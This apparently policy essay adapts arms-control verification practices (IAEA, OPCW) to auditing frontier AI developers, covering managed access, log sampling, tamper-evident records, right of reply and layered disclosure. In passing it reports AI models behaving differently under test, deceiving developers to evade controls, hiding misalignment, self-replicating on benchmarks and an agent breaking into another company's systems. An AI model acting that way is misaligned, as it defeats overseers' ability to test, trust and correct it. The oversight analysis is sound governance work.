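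A "no conclusion" verdict serves a similar purpose when evidence is missing. The IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran gives such verdicts item by item. It lists 22 declared nuclear facilities and one other location, and states that inspectors could meet their obligations only at the Bushehr power plant. At three other sites, the agency "cannot confirm" whether any work related to extracting plutonium is under way.

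This level of detail would matter even more for AI. An assessor of four frontier developers could report that one had supplied biological test results but no logs of internal use, while another had supplied neither. Readers would learn little about any of the four from a general "no conclusion" covering them all.

As a simpler first step, the UK AI Security Institute could publish the names of recent frontier models that it asked to test before release but could not. In early 2026, nothing required it to tell Parliament or the public about such refusals, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). Companies have less reason to agree to testing if they know that a refusal will stay private, though the institute might worry that it would lose its existing access by publishing names.

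### Managed access

Under managed access, a host may hide sensitive items as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Iran's 2021 letter quotes the Additional Protocol's provision letting a state protect commercially sensitive information, among other things. The quotation leaves out the next sentence, which says the arrangements must not prevent inspectors from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared material or activities. An AI developer that offers managed access should accept an equivalent of both sentences.

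The Chemical Weapons Convention gives examples of how a host can limit what inspectors learn during a challenge inspection. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may also limit sample analysis to whether the samples contain chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products, so that inspectors learn nothing about the rest of a firm's recipe. Or it may let inspectors choose some of the buildings at random and enter only those.

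Most of these methods have a workable version for AI. An assessor could test an unreleased model on the developer's computers and take away only the scores that both sides had agreed to share. The developer could remove customers' names from usage logs, and the assessor could choose which logs to read at random. If 1% of a million logs contain misbehaviour, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one log in 10,000 does, the chance falls to 3%, so random sampling is much better at finding common problems than rare ones.

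Software also makes it easier to hide evidence. An inspector in a chemical plant can see that a cloth covers a machine and ask what is under it. A log that someone deleted before the assessor arrived may leave no visible gap. The developer would therefore have to keep an index that its systems write automatically as events occur, and regularly send the assessor a hash of it so that the assessor can detect later changes. This wouldn't reveal events that the systems never recorded.

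Managed access answers only some objections to inspection. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which examines the convention and four other international security arrangements, gives two explanations. One is American concern about proprietary information. The other is a US ambassador's objection that cheats could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities".

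Both objections may have been sincere, but better protection for trade secrets would address only the first. AI developers could likewise argue that inspectors would see too much and still miss a hidden problem, so an assessor has to show both that it can protect secrets and that its tests can find such problems.

Developers can already agree to managed access, and METR's work with unpublished material is partly an example. Assessors can't require it without new law. In Europe, the Commission can partly require it under the EU's power to examine models, but that power doesn't extend to international assessors.

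### Comparing separate sources

The IAEA compares information from states, inspectors and outside sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes this cross-checking as essential to how the agency works.

The IAEA's June report on Iran shows what satellite images can achieve. On 29 March 2026, images showed severe damage at a heavy water plant that Iran had reported as attacked two days earlier, which supported Iran's account. In February, images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Only a visit could establish what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that the tunnels had been illegally attacked.

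Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and looked for an AI version of each. She applied four tests of feasibility:

- technical: how complex the tool would be to build
- institutional: whether it would need cooperation between countries
- political: who would be willing and able to introduce it
- temporal: whether it could start within about a year or would take much longer

She discusses three of the tools in detail.

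| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Source Information System, a database of public material | A public database of model releases, research, patents, chip shipments and incidents | High | Nobody's permission is necessary |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states send more than they must | Extra publications by developers, for example on incidents, audits and the results of adversarial tests | Medium | Companies have to be willing |
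| Physical inventory listing, an itemised account of nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low | A central body would need the power to demand it |

The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. The top-rated tool is easy to introduce because it contains only information that is already public. Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete.

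A database like this for AI still seems worth building, and the IAEA's version is not very demanding. Software collects new material twice a day, tags it by country and facility, and ranks it by likely relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags. An AI database could expose contradictions between a developer's risk report and its research papers or instructions to customers. It could also preserve accounts from people outside the company. Hugging Face, for instance, disclosed an intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were involved.

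The database would need to tag where each claim originated, a feature that matters less in the nuclear case. Ten news articles based on one company announcement are a single source. Much of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from their developers, so an assessor could easily mistake repetition for confirmation.

Voluntary reports are an even less reliable check on the company that writes them. Wasil and colleagues point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Its members have exchanged annual reports on laboratories and disease outbreaks since 1987. The Soviet Union was a member but ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991, with more than 50,000 staff. Other countries learned its extent from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992.

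The closest AI equivalent to those defectors is an employee who reports concerns, and SB 53 protects some of these employees. Their accounts could be one of the few sources on a developer's internal work that the company has not approved. But employees come forward irregularly, so an assessor can't plan an annual report around their accounts. Dependable independent information would have to come from outside tests and inspections, which still require the developer's consent or a new law.

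### Replies and disputes

An inspected party usually gets to respond. The final report of a chemical inspection includes any written comments the state makes at the time about the findings. The IAEA quotes Iran's letters in its reports, and in 2021 it published Iran's 20-page complaint about the agency.

The agency also makes clear which of Iran's replies it has been unable to check, so readers get Iran's account without having to take it as established. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the uninspected enrichment plant at Isfahan had been "subjected to" attack. In its June report, the agency repeats this claim but adds that it doesn't know exactly where the plant is and so can't verify its condition.

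AI assessors can adopt a right of reply immediately. METR already considers developers' comments before publication. A formal version could give the developer two weeks to respond and then print its response in full, apart from dangerous details. The assessor would correct factual errors but keep control of its conclusions. This is much safer for readers than giving the developer a veto, which Anthropic had over METR's October review but chose not to use.

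Disagreements about secrecy are harder to settle. The OPCW has a Confidentiality Commission for them, and in its 2021 complaint Iran asked the IAEA to consider creating one too. The commission meets every year, and in May 2024 its members practised conciliation and arbitration on an invented case, with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The court has served as the commission's registry under a 1998 agreement, so that OPCW staff who might be party to a dispute don't administer it.

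Melono described the commission as ready to act "if called upon", which suggests that its work is mostly preparation. Knowing where a complaint would go may still reassure states. But the commission's annual exercises are no evidence that it could repair the damage from a serious leak.

Not all fights over confidentiality fit this model either. After an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, two OPCW inspectors challenged how the organisation had reached its findings. Its leaders penalised them for alleged breaches of confidentiality. Transcend's *‘Highly Protected’*, which takes the inspectors' side, reports that one of them successfully challenged his censure before the International Labour Organisation's tribunal. The OPCW has stood by its conclusion about the attack. Whoever was right about Douma, an organisation that punishes leaks also needs a protected way for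 its experts to record dissent. Otherwise, outsiders may suspect that it uses secrecy to silence those experts.

A developer and a national testing institute could create a simple version of the commission now by putting an arbitration clause in their contract. They could use the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which also handles disputes involving private parties. The arbitrators should hear both complaints that the developer has withheld too much and complaints that the assessor has leaked information. Governments would have to set up an international commission for AI, because the UN panel has no confidentiality rules to break.

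### AI reports that already work in layers

Governments have begun to publish reduced versions of confidential AI evidence. The UK AI Security Institute pools results from many models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which first appeared in December 2025. Rost cites the report's findings that frontier models could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of an expert with more than ten years' experience, and that success rates on self-replication benchmarks had passed 60%. The institute considered real-world self-replication unlikely under the conditions at the time.

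A policymaker can learn from this report that capabilities are rising and roughly how fast. Pooling makes it much harder to tell which company's model did what, so the report can't confirm a particular developer's claims. Pooling probably also makes developers more willing to give the institute access.

The institute has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so an outside researcher can run public tests on a released model and see whether the results fit the trend. Nobody outside the IAEA can make a similar check on Finland's plutonium. Outside researchers still cannot check unreleased models or the institute's private tests this way.

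The EU Code of Practice has both a confidential and a public layer. Signatories send model reports to the EU's AI Office in confidence. They have to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. The public can check which companies have signed and whether a summary exists, but not whether the summary is a fair account of the full report.

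The AI Office could largely fix this without releasing any secrets. It holds both versions, and could state that it had compared them and found no omission that would change a reader's view of the risk. The Code does not require such a statement. It would resemble METR's statement on redactions, but would come from a regulator with legal powers.

The public will learn even less from California's incident summaries. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because only a few companies will be reporting, readers may still guess which company was involved in a distinctive incident.

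The definition of an incident is a bigger problem for interpreting the count. Theft of model weights or loss of control qualifies as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Agents can break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, without clearly meeting any of these conditions, so the official count could accurately be zero in a year with several alarming break-ins.

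Readers could interpret the summary better if the office also published how many reports it received, how many it judged to fall outside the definition, and how many developers sent at least one. The office might have to give the last figure as a range because the sector is so small.

### What disclosure can't reveal

Rost's paper offers a reason to expect only limited benefits from any of these methods. It rates six existing arrangements on six dimensions drawn from political theory:

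- legitimacy: whether those affected could accept the reasons for decisions
- accountability: whether someone must explain their conduct and face consequences
- corrigibility: whether outsiders can correct or stop an AI system
- non-domination: whether affected people can contest decisions
- subsidiarity: whether authority sits at the right level of government
- institutional resilience: whether the arrangement can withstand shocks

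The IAEA's safeguards rate "strong" on accountability but "strained" on two of the six dimensions, corrigibility and non-domination. The EU AI Act rates strained on three. The UK institute rates strained or failing on four, and AI companies' voluntary commitments rate strained or failing on all six.

These ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost acknowledges that the sample can't separate the effects of weak institutions from those of highly capable AI. The UK institute fails on corrigibility mainly because it lacks the power to compel anyone, which Parliament could grant. The ratings don't prove that governing advanced AI is impossible.

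Rost more usefully distinguishes between kinds of secrecy. If a company conceals something an outsider could understand, forcing it to disclose this solves the problem. Disclosure helps much less if the model behaves differently under test, because even someone with the weights and training logs may be unable to predict what it will do in use. Rost adds that disclosure is also insufficient if the company sets the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results itself.

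The last claim seems too pessimistic, since layered disclosure can bring in an outside reader who disagrees with the company, as METR has done. Rost also attributes the IAEA's strong accountability to physical measurement, although the agency's most valued finding depends heavily on judgement. But the point about models that behave differently under test is serious, and better secrecy rules will not solve the problem.

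Wasil and colleagues instead describe a trade-off in which more transparency makes verification easier but exposes more secrets. They expect countries to accept more transparency as the danger seems greater. This view fits facts that a developer already has, such as how many incidents it recorded or which tests it ran. Rost's view fits cases where nobody has the facts yet. For example, if neither the developer nor the assessor can tell whether a model is hiding severe misalignment, neither has a confidential answer to summarise.

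The table therefore rates each element by whether an assessor could put it into practice, on the assumption that the underlying evidence exists.

| Element | What it requires | Could AI assessors use it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graded confidentiality classes | Definitions based on harm, review dates, readers with a duty to protect the documents, and a way to challenge the developer's choice | Now, by contract. The UN panel would first need handling rules |
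| Published list of what was withheld and why | Someone independent who has seen both versions | Now. SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify redactions in some documents |
| Explicit "no conclusion" verdict | A published list of required evidence, and freedom to report gaps | Now |
| Cross-checking of separate streams | Sources that do not all depend on the developer | Now for public sources. A dependable stream of outside inspections needs new law |
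| Managed access | An agreed question, a reliable index of records, and tests able to answer the question | Now if the developer consents. An international right to it needs new law |
| Right of reply | A deadline, and an assessor that controls its own conclusions | Now |
| Body for confidentiality disputes | Rules that someone can break, independent arbitrators, and a remedy | Now through arbitration clauses. An international commission needs action by governments |
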